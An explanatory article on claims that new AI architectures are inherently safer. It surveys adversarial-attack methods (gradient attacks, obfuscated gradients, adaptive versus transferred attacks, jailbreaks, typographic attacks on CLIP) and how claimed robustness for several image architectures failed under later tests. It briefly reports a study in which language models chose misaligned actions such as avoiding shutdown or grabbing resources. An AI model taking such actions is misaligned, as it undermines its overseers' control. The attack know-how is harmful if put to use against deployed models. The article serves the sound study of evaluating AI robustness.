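# Claims that a new AI architecture is inherently safer, and how they have fared

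## What does it mean to call an AI architecture inherently safer?

An AI model's architecture determines which operations turn an input into an output, in what order, and which parts of the model are used. Image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots use different architectures, and researchers keep proposing new ones. They usually make claims about a new design's speed or accuracy. For some designs, they also claim inherent safety, meaning that the design itself makes a model harder to attack or misuse than its predecessors.

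Calling an architecture *inherently* safer means claiming that the design itself makes models safer, so any developer who adopts it gets the benefit. A model can also be safer than its predecessor because its developer spent longer training it to refuse dangerous requests or put a filter in front of it, but another developer would not get those benefits just by adopting the same architecture. Checking a claim of inherent safety therefore requires finding out what else differed between the old and new models, and how hard anyone tried to break the new one.

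### Architecture, data, safety training and deployment

An AI system's architecture, training data, safety training and deployment together determine how safely it behaves. Safety training follows the main training run and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Deployment covers everything a company adds to the finished model, including filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who gets access, and the choice to show or hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Changing any one of the data, safety training or deployment can greatly change a safety measurement, even if the architecture stays the same.

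*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how training data affects a model's behavior. The researchers trained several versions of one language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), changing only the training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text plus about 1 percent of invented documents in which AI systems behave well. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or grabbing resources. The ordinary version chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the other version 9 percent. On questions that the invented documents did not cover, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. Both versions then went through identical further training. When they were afterward instructed to be helpful, honest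 and harmless, the rates on the original questions were 34 and 9 percent.

Training after the main run can matter as much. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) scored 121 language models from 0 to 100 on nine properties. They also compared some of them with distilled versions, which are trained to imitate the outputs of a larger model. Distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut the score for withstanding deliberately altered sentences from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. A different distillation recipe lowered that score moderately for a Llama model and raised it for a Qwen model.

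Deployment can change how often a model produces harmful output, without any retraining. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has safeguards lifted in some areas. Claude Fable 5, for general use, routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A tester who sent the same hacking requests to both products would very probably measure different rates of harmful output, and none of the difference would come from architecture.

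Hiding a model's reasoning can also lower its measured rate of unsafe responses. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Across four such models, on one set of harmful requests, an average of 16.3 percent of responses contained harmful material in the reasoning or the answer. The average was 10.8 percent when counting only the final answers, which are all that a user sees when a product hides the reasoning.

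Testing a claim about architecture requires holding the data, safety training and deployment fixed. A matched comparison does this by giving two architectures the same data, size, training and safety training. Each of the training runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of time on high-end processors, for models far smaller than the leading ones. Comparing existing models takes much less computing.

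Li and colleagues compared the safety of 32 open models, and the three safest were all mixture-of-experts models, which run each input through only some of their parameters. They did not credit the design, because the developers' safety data and training methods were not comparable. They also noted that Google's Gemma 3 27B, a dense model that uses all its parameters on every input, did better in the same test than several large mixture-of-experts models.

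The term "reasoning model" mainly describes how a model was trained, rather than its architecture. Developers now often train two specialised versions of one base model, one to follow instructions directly and one to work through a problem at length before answering. Li and colleagues also found a significant gap in safety between the two versions for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, although each pair shared the same base. Whether or not reasoning models are safer, architecture cannot explain a difference between two models that share it.

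### Four properties that share the name "safety"

Even a perfectly matched comparison measures some particular property, and researchers use "safe" and "robust" for at least four.

Of the properties that "inherently safer" can refer to, resistance to adversarial examples has the longest research record. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the standard case, in which an attacker makes changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice, and a classifier puts it in a category the attacker chose. Researchers usually cap the size of the change, for instance at 8/255 of each pixel's range, and count the misclassified pictures.

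Robustness to changed data is a model's ability to handle inputs that differ from its training data because they come from another time, place or set of conditions, not because an attacker altered them. Deniz and colleagues measure it by rewriting ordinary sentences in Shakespearean or biblical style, and by adding typing errors, then checking whether a model still classifies them correctly.

Refusing a plain harmful request, such as one for help with a crime, is easier than refusing one that uses a jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse.

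Ease of inspection is how easily people can see what a model is computing or about to do, for example by reading its intermediate reasoning. It doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it gives people a chance to notice problems. A system's output can be acceptable even when its internal steps are not. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that in AI agents that plan and use software tools, a filter can stop the unsafe final response while the agent's planning, memory and tool use remain compromised.

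Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for another, as the two versions of refusal show most plainly. Deniz and colleagues score DeepSeek-R1 at 97.4 for safety alignment, which largely measures whether a model handles harmful requests properly, but at 51.8 for robustness to jailbreaks. They score Qwen3.5-27B at 85.6 for safety alignment and 99.5 for robustness to jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues also conclude, from experiments with two smaller models, that strong refusal of plain requests does not imply resistance to jailbreaks.

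Across the models in *aiXamine*, scores for adversarial robustness and for changed data have a high correlation of 0.75, so one could reasonably serve as a rough guide to the other. That still leaves a little under half of the variation unexplained, and Deniz and colleagues suspect that general capability drives both scores. If they are right, a new architecture could do well on both tests just because it is better at reading sentences.

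Resistance to adversarial examples is even weaker evidence that a design resists jailbreaks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) explains why. With images, a limit on the size of the change keeps the problem well defined by ruling out trivial attacks, such as replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A jailbreak attacker can write anything of any length, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was. The paper acknowledges that blocking one kind of behaviour in every context might still be conceptually simpler than classifying every picture correctly. Either way, a design tested only on small pixel changes has not been tested against the unrestricted attacks a chatbot faces.

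### Three strengths of claim

Claims also differ in strength. The weakest is that a model with the new architecture had a lower attack success rate in some test. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a wrong or harmful output, according to a stated judge. This is an observation that anyone with the same models and test can check.

A stronger claim is that the architecture causes the lower rate. Calling an architecture "inherently" safer implies at least this much. The natural way to test it is a matched comparison, between models that differ in architecture but share the same data and safety training. Repeating the original test does not help, because any difference in data or safety training will affect the result again.

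The strongest form of the claim is a guarantee by construction, a safety property that follows provably from the design under stated assumptions. It requires a proof, and no number of failed attacks can replace one. For classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues point to certified techniques and to formal verification, which proves facts about a model's output mathematically. These methods reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computing. They also need a property that can be stated exactly, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Partly for that reason, Rando and colleagues see little hope of putting defences for language models on principled foundations. A guarantee about a language model will therefore have to cover something narrower than "never produces anything harmful".

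Even the weakest claim depends on how the model's outputs are judged. Judging an image classifier is mechanical because its label is either right or wrong. For a language model, researchers need to determine whether an answer is harmful, and they usually give that job to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many automatic judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. A strong attack can fool the judge along with the model. And a defence that uses the same judge internally to block bad answers will get a perfect score by definition.

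Judges can also err at different rates on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what follows. If an attack truly succeeds with probability *a*, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

measured rate = (*t* × *a*) + (*f* × (1 − *a*))

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems are equally safe, with *a* = 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. On one system it catches 76 percent of the successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of the failures, so the measured rate is 0.46. On the other the figures are 90 and 30 percent, and the measured rate is 0.60. A reader would see a gap of 14 points in safety where none exists. This is an awkward problem for comparisons between architectures,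 because a new design may well produce text of a different length or style from the text on which someone checked the judge.

The number of tries also matters. A request with a 1 percent chance of success on one try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in one published comparison of two attacks, one attack got 392 tries per request and the other got one.

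### What the attacker knows

Every attack success rate depends on a threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, sees and can change. Threat models range from white-box, where the attacker has full access, including the architecture and all the parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and value white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. The worst case is usually more informative for a claim about architecture, because a model may withstand black-box attacks thanks to a filter or restricted access, which are part of its deployment.

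*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as the model, so it is not a property of the model itself. Changing any of those other factors changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

The origin of the attack is the most important part of the test procedure for a new architecture. A transferred attack was designed for an older architecture and is applied unchanged to the new one, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the model or defence under test. New architectures tend to be tested against transferred attacks first because those already exist. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Sometimes a defence has only masked the gradients, the signals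 that many attacks follow, and left the weakness in place.

Transferred and adaptive attacks can have very different success rates. As an invented example, suppose testers try 100 harmful requests on a new language model, and 10 succeed with a transferred attack while 80 succeed with an adaptive one.

The 10 measures how the new model fares against attackers who reuse old tools. If the same attack scored 70 out of 100 against the old model, the drop is real, and a company whose attackers mostly reuse old tools has some reason to welcome it for a while. But the attack may have relied on a feature of the old architecture that the new one lacks, in which case it would have failed whether or not the new model was safe. Kaur considers an attack that would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failure then shifts the odds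 ninefold towards "safe". If the two percentages are equal, a failure doesn't shift the odds at all. A transferred attack on an unfamiliar design may be close to that second case, and nobody can tell until someone tries an attack suited to the design.

Provided the judge is right, an attacker who studies the model can get at least 80 of these requests through, and a better attack could only raise that number. The 10 therefore cannot be read as general resistance. We still don't know whether the new architecture is better than the old one, because nobody in the example has attacked the old model with the same effort. If an adaptive attack on the old model also got 80, the new model's apparent advantage lasted only until attackers adapted to it. If it got 95, the new model keeps some advantage, and a matched comparison could then establish whether the architecture produced it.

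## How did the first such claims fare in image recognition?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers reported that four new kinds of image classifier resisted adversarial examples better than convolutional networks, the standard design of the time. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture to pick out edges, textures and shapes. The new designs were capsule networks, neural ordinary differential equations, Bayesian neural networks and vision transformers. Most of the claimed advantages disappeared in later tests, published from 2019 to 2024. For three of the designs, the main problem was that the original attacks were too weak or didn't work properly on the new design. For the fourth, the main problem was a flawed comparison with convolutional networks.

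### How gradient attacks find adversarial examples

A classifier turns pixel values into a score for each category, and a *loss* measures how wrong those scores are. During training, software computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker with white-box access can keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel got slightly brighter. Changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss makes the scores more wrong.

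The simplest version takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, where *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label, *L* is the loss, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

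One big step is a crude guess, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original picture. The repeated version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The repeated attack is normally much stronger, and testers often run it for 20, 40 or even 1,000 steps.

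The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. With ten categories, guessing would score 10 percent, and a good attack can lower a model's score well below that.

### How a design can hide its gradients

Both formulas depend on a useful gradient, but a model can have adversarial examples all around a picture without giving the attacker one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem "obfuscated gradients" and traced it to three causes. Gradients can be *shattered*, meaning missing or wrong, when a model includes an operation with no derivative or has numerical errors. They can be *stochastic* when the model makes random choices, so that a single run gives a misleading direction. They can also vanish or explode when a computation feeds its output back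 into itself many times.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, using attacks adapted to each. The other two used adversarial training, in which the model learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. The better of the two kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

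Some of the nine defences obfuscated gradients on purpose, for example by processing the picture before it reached an ordinary classifier. But according to the paper, a network's design can also break gradient attacks by accident, which is the danger for a new architecture.

An attack is probably malfunctioning if it fails any of the following checks. A repeated attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack, and a white-box attack more often than a black-box one, because the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Raising ε should raise the attack's success rate, up to 100 percent when there is no limit. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Several of these failures appear in the cases below, sometimes in the original paper's own results.

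### Capsule networks

A capsule is a group of neurons that together represent one thing in a picture, including its pose (position and orientation). Capsules for the parts of an object produce predictions, called votes, of the whole object's pose. A repeated calculation called routing identifies votes that agree, and the capsule for the whole object becomes active when votes form a tight cluster.

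In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) described a capsule network that made 45 percent fewer errors than the best previous result on a set of photographs of toys. They also reported "far more resistance to white box adversarial attacks" than a baseline convolutional network. The evidence was experimental, with no supporting theory. Under a one-step attack, the capsule network's accuracy never dropped below 20 percent, the level of chance with five kinds of toy, while the convolutional network's accuracy fell well below chance. The capsule network also did better under a multi-step attack.

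Hinton and colleagues checked for broken gradients. The capsule network's gradients contained fewer zeros than the convolutional network's and were about 100 times smaller. In a known case of numerical failure, the gap had been 16 orders of magnitude. The researchers also reported that the capsule network did not do noticeably better than the convolutional network on adversarial pictures made with a separate convolutional network, which counted against their claim. The capsule network's advantage appeared only when the attack had to use its own gradients.

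Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, ran four attacks on pairs of capsule and convolutional networks, using four image datasets. The accuracies of the two networks in each pair differed by at most 0.25 points. They measured the average size of the change each attack needed, rather than fixing ε, so a larger number means a model is harder to fool. They concluded that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily as convolutional neural networks".

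The results were mixed. Attacks had to change images more to fool the capsule network than the convolutional one in 9 of the 16 comparisons, and less in the other 7. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the capsule network was harder to fool with all four attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was easier to fool with three of them; the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest available, needed an average change of 0.23 for the capsule network and 0.37 for the convolutional one. The capsule network's largest advantage was on pictures of house numbers, against an attack that looks for a single change that fools a network on many pictures (8.59 against 2.46). These results contradict the general claim that capsule networks are harder to fool, but they don't show that the two designs are equally easy to fool in every case.

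Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that the routing calculation was obfuscating the gradients, so they computed the attack's loss from a plain average of the votes, without routing. The attacked model still used routing to classify the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the capsule network had 17.3 percent robust accuracy under the standard repeated attack and 4.83 percent under the attack on the votes. A comparable convolutional network scored 0. On pictures of house numbers, the capsule network's robust accuracy fell from 34.82 percent to 8.11 percent.

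Capsule networks therefore kept an advantage of a few points, but Gu and colleagues did not count this in their favor, because capsule networks have more parameters and a still better attack might close the gap. Adversarial training nearly closed it. After such training, the best capsule network scored 44.12 percent on CIFAR-10 under the vote attack, and the convolutional network scored 43.91 percent under the standard one. On house numbers, the convolutional network was slightly ahead.

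Both re-tests used an earlier kind of capsule with a different routing method, and Gu and colleagues expected that their attack would need changes to work on the 2018 version. These papers therefore did not directly overturn the original experiment. By 2021, though, there was little reason left to think that capsules as such make a classifier robust.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

Many convolutional networks are *residual* networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input: the new state equals the old state plus *f*(old state). A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces this series of jumps with continuous change:

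dz/dt = f(z(t), t)

The input is the state *z* at time 0, and the output is the state at a later time *T*. A numerical solver computes the path between them in small steps.

In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) claimed that neural ODEs have "intrinsic robustness" and gave a mathematical reason. The paths that a model's state follows from different starting points never cross. If the state is a single number, the path from a slightly altered input stays between the paths of its neighbours, so its output stays between theirs. Ordinary convolutional networks don't have this limit.

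The argument is weaker than it looks because paths that don't cross can still spread far apart, so lying between them may offer little protection. In many dimensions, paths can also pass around each other without touching. Yan and colleagues acknowledged part of this, noting that the distance between two outputs can grow exponentially with a property of *f* that is hard to control. They proposed a modified design to limit this growth.

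The experiments used similar parameter counts and the same training settings for both designs. On house numbers, with changes of up to 5/255, the neural ODE kept 43.0 percent accuracy under the one-step attack and the convolutional network kept 13.7. The researchers then trained both designs with random noise added to some pictures and used the repeated attack. Accuracy on house numbers was 27.2 percent for the neural ODE and 14.0 for the convolutional network. On a ten-category set of larger photographs, it was 12.3 and 11.2, a difference within the variation between training runs. The neural ODE did have an advantage against these attacks, but it was smallest on the most realistic pictures.

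*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents a striking robustness result and then, unusually, challenges it. The researchers designed a neural ODE block and proved it stable, meaning that a small enough change to the input produces only a small change in the output. The theorem does not guarantee that the changes an attacker may make are small enough. They put one such block at the front of a residual network, trained the network on ordinary images, and compared it with an adversarially trained residual network on CIFAR-10.

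| Test | Network with stable ODE block | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| Repeated gradient attack, 20 steps | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| Repeated gradient attack, 1,000 steps | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss | 0% | 39.77% |
| Attack that uses no gradients | 11.68% | 65.97% |

In the last row, an attack without gradients did far more damage than one with full access to them, which is one of the warning signs. The first three rows alone would make the new block seem to beat the best known defence without losing accuracy.

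Huang and colleagues traced the apparent protection to the solver, the numerical method used to compute the answer. Some solvers adjust the length of each step as they run, which disturbs the gradients. When the researchers switched to solvers with fixed steps, robust accuracy under the repeated attack fell to 0, both for their stable design and for a standard neural ODE. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed high. The stability theorem contributed little to the apparent protection.

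That explanation doesn't fully cover the 2019 results. Yan and colleagues used a fixed-step solver with steps of 0.1, whereas the fixed steps in the 2020 paper had length 1, which makes the simplest solver equivalent to an ordinary residual network. The smaller advantage they reported may have had another source. But they tested it only with the two basic gradient attacks, and the 2020 results are a good reason not to rely on those alone.

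The claim persisted in a weaker form. In *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Anumasa and Srijith (2021) still rated neural ODEs as more robust than residual networks, but "far away" from the robustness that many applications need. They too found that the choice of solver matters. Purohit's *Ortho-ODE* (2023) still took the "natural robustness" of these models as a starting point and tried to explain and improve it. The fairest reading is that neural ODEs may have a modest advantage over plain convolutional networks against basic attacks, and that Huang and colleagues showed how a much larger advantage can be illusory.

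### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each. It predicts by drawing many sets of values and averaging the answers. Researchers made the same kind of claim for it, although it is more a way of training and combining networks than a new layout of layers.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, went further than the capsule and neural ODE papers and proved a theorem about attacks. Realistic pictures occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, most of which look like static. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on that surface, so the gradient along the surface is zero too. What remains is the gradient pointing off the surface, where there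 was no training data to pin the network down. For every network that fits the data, there is another that fits it equally well and has the opposite gradient in that direction. Averaged over all of them, the gradients cancel:

⟨∇ₓL(x, w)⟩ = 0

where the angle brackets mean an average over the parameter values *w*. An attacker who follows this average gradient has nowhere to go.

Carbone and colleagues state that their result holds in the limit of infinite data and very large networks, for the exact distribution over parameters, and when no parameter values are favoured beforehand. They expected considerable protection to remain in practice, and reported that gradient attacks failed on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

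Even within its limit, the theorem covers less than "robust" suggests. It concerns only the gradient at the picture itself, and even if that gradient is zero, the loss can still be high a short distance away. Athalye and colleagues had warned about a similar situation two years earlier.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the published code and found mistakes in the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. Very large internal scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to exactly zero for many pictures. The code also twice applied softmax, the last step, which turns scores into probabilities.

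The corrections reversed the result. For networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method widely regarded as the gold standard, the reported robust accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.0 percent under the one-step attack and 97.0 percent under the repeated one. Feng and colleagues measured 11.62 and 2.19 percent. For a faster approximate method, accuracy under the repeated attack fell from 93.8 percent to 0.07 percent. A careful reader could have suspected the original numbers, because the repeated attack had been slightly less effective than the one-step attack.

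The researchers also trained new Bayesian networks with four methods and attacked them on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the repeated attack was about 4 to 5 percent. Across the three datasets, they found no significant difference between the Bayesian networks and ordinary ones.

Bayesian networks were also promoted on the grounds that, even if they couldn't resist an attack, they might detect it by being unsure of their answer. A 2018 paper by Smith and Gal reported evidence for this. Feng and colleagues found errors in that code too, and after they fixed them, uncertainty was no better than chance at separating attacked pictures from clean ones. In a further test, networks trained on handwritten digits had to reject pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. Small changes to the clothing pictures made the networks reject the genuine digits instead.

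Feng and colleagues argue that the theorem explains nothing about networks people can actually train, though they do not dispute the theorem itself. On the evidence from 2024, the practical claim is the most thoroughly refuted of the four. A Bayesian network's uncertainty may still be useful in other ways, for instance with unfamiliar pictures that nobody has tampered with.

### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

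A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and uses self-attention, which lets information from each patch influence every other patch. Transformers already dominated language processing, and by 2021 they were competing with convolutional networks on images. Several papers soon reported that vision transformers were also much more robust.

The main problem this time was unequal comparisons rather than hidden gradients. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that two prominent studies had compared a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters to a transformer with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, length of training and the methods for varying the training pictures. Any of these differences could have produced the gap in robustness.

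Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with 22 million parameters and a convolutional network with 25 million on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the same length of time. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures was almost identical, at 76.8 and 76.9 percent. Against a strong set of combined attacks limited to tiny changes of 0.001 per pixel, the transformer scored 22.1 percent and the convolutional network 17.8 percent, but at the more usual limit of 4/255, both scored 0.

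Neither model was robust enough for a useful comparison, so the researchers gave both adversarial training. The transformer then scored 40.32 percent against a 100-step gradient attack, and the convolutional network scored 32.26 percent. The convolutional network's activation function, the simple formula applied to each neuron's output, had a sharp corner at zero. Replacing only this function with the smooth one that transformers use raised the network's score to 40.27 percent. Under the combined attacks, the two designs scored 35.51 and 35.50 percent.

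The paper treats this change as part of the transformer's "training recipe", but an activation function is part of how a model arranges its computation, so it belongs to the architecture. Architecture therefore did matter here, since one small, portable part of it made a difference of eight points. Getting those points didn't require self-attention, the feature that defines a transformer.

Another test put small, visibly altered patches on the pictures. The transformer kept 47.7 percent accuracy and the convolutional network 19.7 percent. This time the difference did come from training. The transformer had been trained on pictures that were cropped, mixed and pasted together, which makes a model less likely to be misled by a patch that doesn't belong. When the convolutional network was trained with two of the same techniques, its accuracy rose to 52.4 percent, above the transformer's.

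The comparison still wasn't perfectly matched, because each design kept its own optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts parameters during training. They weren't swapped because adversarial training of the convolutional network collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, and the transformer lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy with the convolutional network's training recipe. When a design depends on its own training method, as sometimes happens, it is unclear what it would mean to train both designs the same way.

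The transformer kept one advantage in the 2021 tests, on changed data rather than attacks. It led by 9.0 points on difficult natural photographs, by 9.9 on pictures with blur, noise and other common damage, and by 4.7 on pictures stripped of their normal textures. Bai and colleagues could not explain this lead through training, as they had with the attacks, and credited self-attention itself.

About seven months later, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) contradicted that conclusion. The team, which included two of the 2021 authors, gave CNNs three other features of transformers. They cut the picture into patches at the start, used larger filters, and removed some of the activation and normalisation layers (normalisation layers rescale values between steps). The resulting networks had no self-attention, and they matched or beat transformers on changed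 data.

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared the best recent models of both kinds and reached a similar conclusion. Modern convolutional networks could be as robust and reliable as transformers, and sometimes more so, but there was "no clear winner". Both kinds also had similar weaknesses, such as relying too much on texture and background.

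As of 2022, transformers did outperform older convolutional networks on changed data, and architecture contributed to that lead. But the explanation for it was wrong, because the benefit came from several design choices that either family can adopt. A developer who wanted the benefit did not have to switch to a transformer.

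## Did learning from images and text together make models more robust?

In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, an image model that learned from captions instead of category labels. It kept much more of its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than earlier classifiers did. Researchers later attributed most of that gain to the variety of its training pictures and found that the captions contributed little or nothing. Connecting images to words also created new ways to mislead a model, some of which worked on chat models built on CLIP's image encoder.

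### How CLIP matches images with captions

An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A multimodal encoder does this for more than one kind of input, such as pictures and text, and places the embeddings in a shared space. The embedding of a dog photograph should be close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog" and far from that of "a photo of a bus".

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step used a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions, which can be paired in *N* × *N* ways. Only *N* of those pairings are real. Training increased the similarity of the real pairs and reduced the similarity of the other *N*² − *N*, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between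 an image embedding *I* and a text embedding *T*:

similarity = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions of each category and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification, because the user can supply a new list of categories without training the model on any examples of them.

CLIP's image encoder can have either of the main designs from the previous section. Radford and colleagues trained versions with five different convolutional networks and three vision transformers as the image encoder, so CLIP is more a training method than an architecture.

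### Effective robustness

Classifiers trained on ImageNet do much worse on pictures from other sources. Radford and colleagues used seven such datasets, which test robustness to changed data rather than resistance to attack. One repeats ImageNet's own collection process with new photographs. The others contain sketches; artworks and other renditions; everyday objects against random backgrounds and at odd angles; natural photographs that an earlier network got wrong; and frames from two video collections. A standard convolutional network made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet's test pictures.

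Comparing raw accuracy on these datasets would be misleading, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the others too. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers first fit a curve, β, that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the changed data from its accuracy on ImageNet. They then measure how far a new model exceeds the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

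Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points of accuracy on the repeated version of ImageNet, while CLIP models typically lose about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). At equal ImageNet accuracy, this gives CLIP models an effective robustness of about 6 points. Across all seven datasets, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on changed data.

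Radford and colleagues also found that the effective robustness almost disappeared when they kept CLIP's image encoder but fitted a new final classifier to ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, while average accuracy on the changed data fell slightly. Because the encoder had not changed, its architecture alone could not have made the classifier robust. They did not determine what had, but named the large and varied training set and the use of language as two possible causes.

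### Training data or language?

Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, the mix of pictures, captions in training, text descriptions in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. They did not retest architecture, because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither architecture nor model size affected CLIP's robustness. They ruled out the number of pictures based on earlier work, which showed that removing training pictures at random lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

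To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs and this text, as CLIP is trained, and another with the same image encoder and photographs but with category labels instead of text. The two had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

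In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tested whether they could get the same robustness with almost no language. They used about 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training was known to produce a robust model. They trained an image encoder on the pictures alone, then searched the captions for category names, which gave them labels for 11 percent of the pictures. The resulting classifier scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on changed data. A CLIP model with the same type of vision transformer, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two models had similar effective robustness.

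The remaining two candidates did no better. Varying the test descriptions in over a hundred ways produced no more effective robustness than mixing in random guesses would, and contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone produced little or none. That left the mix of training pictures as the remaining explanation. On this account, captions helped indirectly, by letting OpenAI use a huge variety of pictures without paying anyone to label them.

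The experiments are well matched, but they are smaller in scale than CLIP, whose robustness they explain. Fang and colleagues could not retrain models on OpenAI's private dataset, and their Flickr models had less than half the ImageNet accuracy of the best CLIP models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, a 2023 paper, still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question, although it listed only the loss function, the dataset and the captions as candidates, not the architecture.

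The gain was also limited to one kind of robustness. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models, except on naturally changed data.

### Written words in pictures

CLIP also had a weakness that ordinary classifiers lacked. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to pictures of spiders, of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and of the word "spider". Such neurons may help explain why CLIP copes well with sketches and cartoons, but they also let a word in a picture count as evidence of the thing it names.

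The researchers tested this by adding a misleading word to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. CLIP had classified 74.2 percent of them correctly beforehand. The most successful words changed about 7 percent of the pixels and got CLIP to choose the wrong category 97 percent of the time, though others worked on fewer than half of the pictures. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of these findings two months after CLIP appeared, noted that the attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

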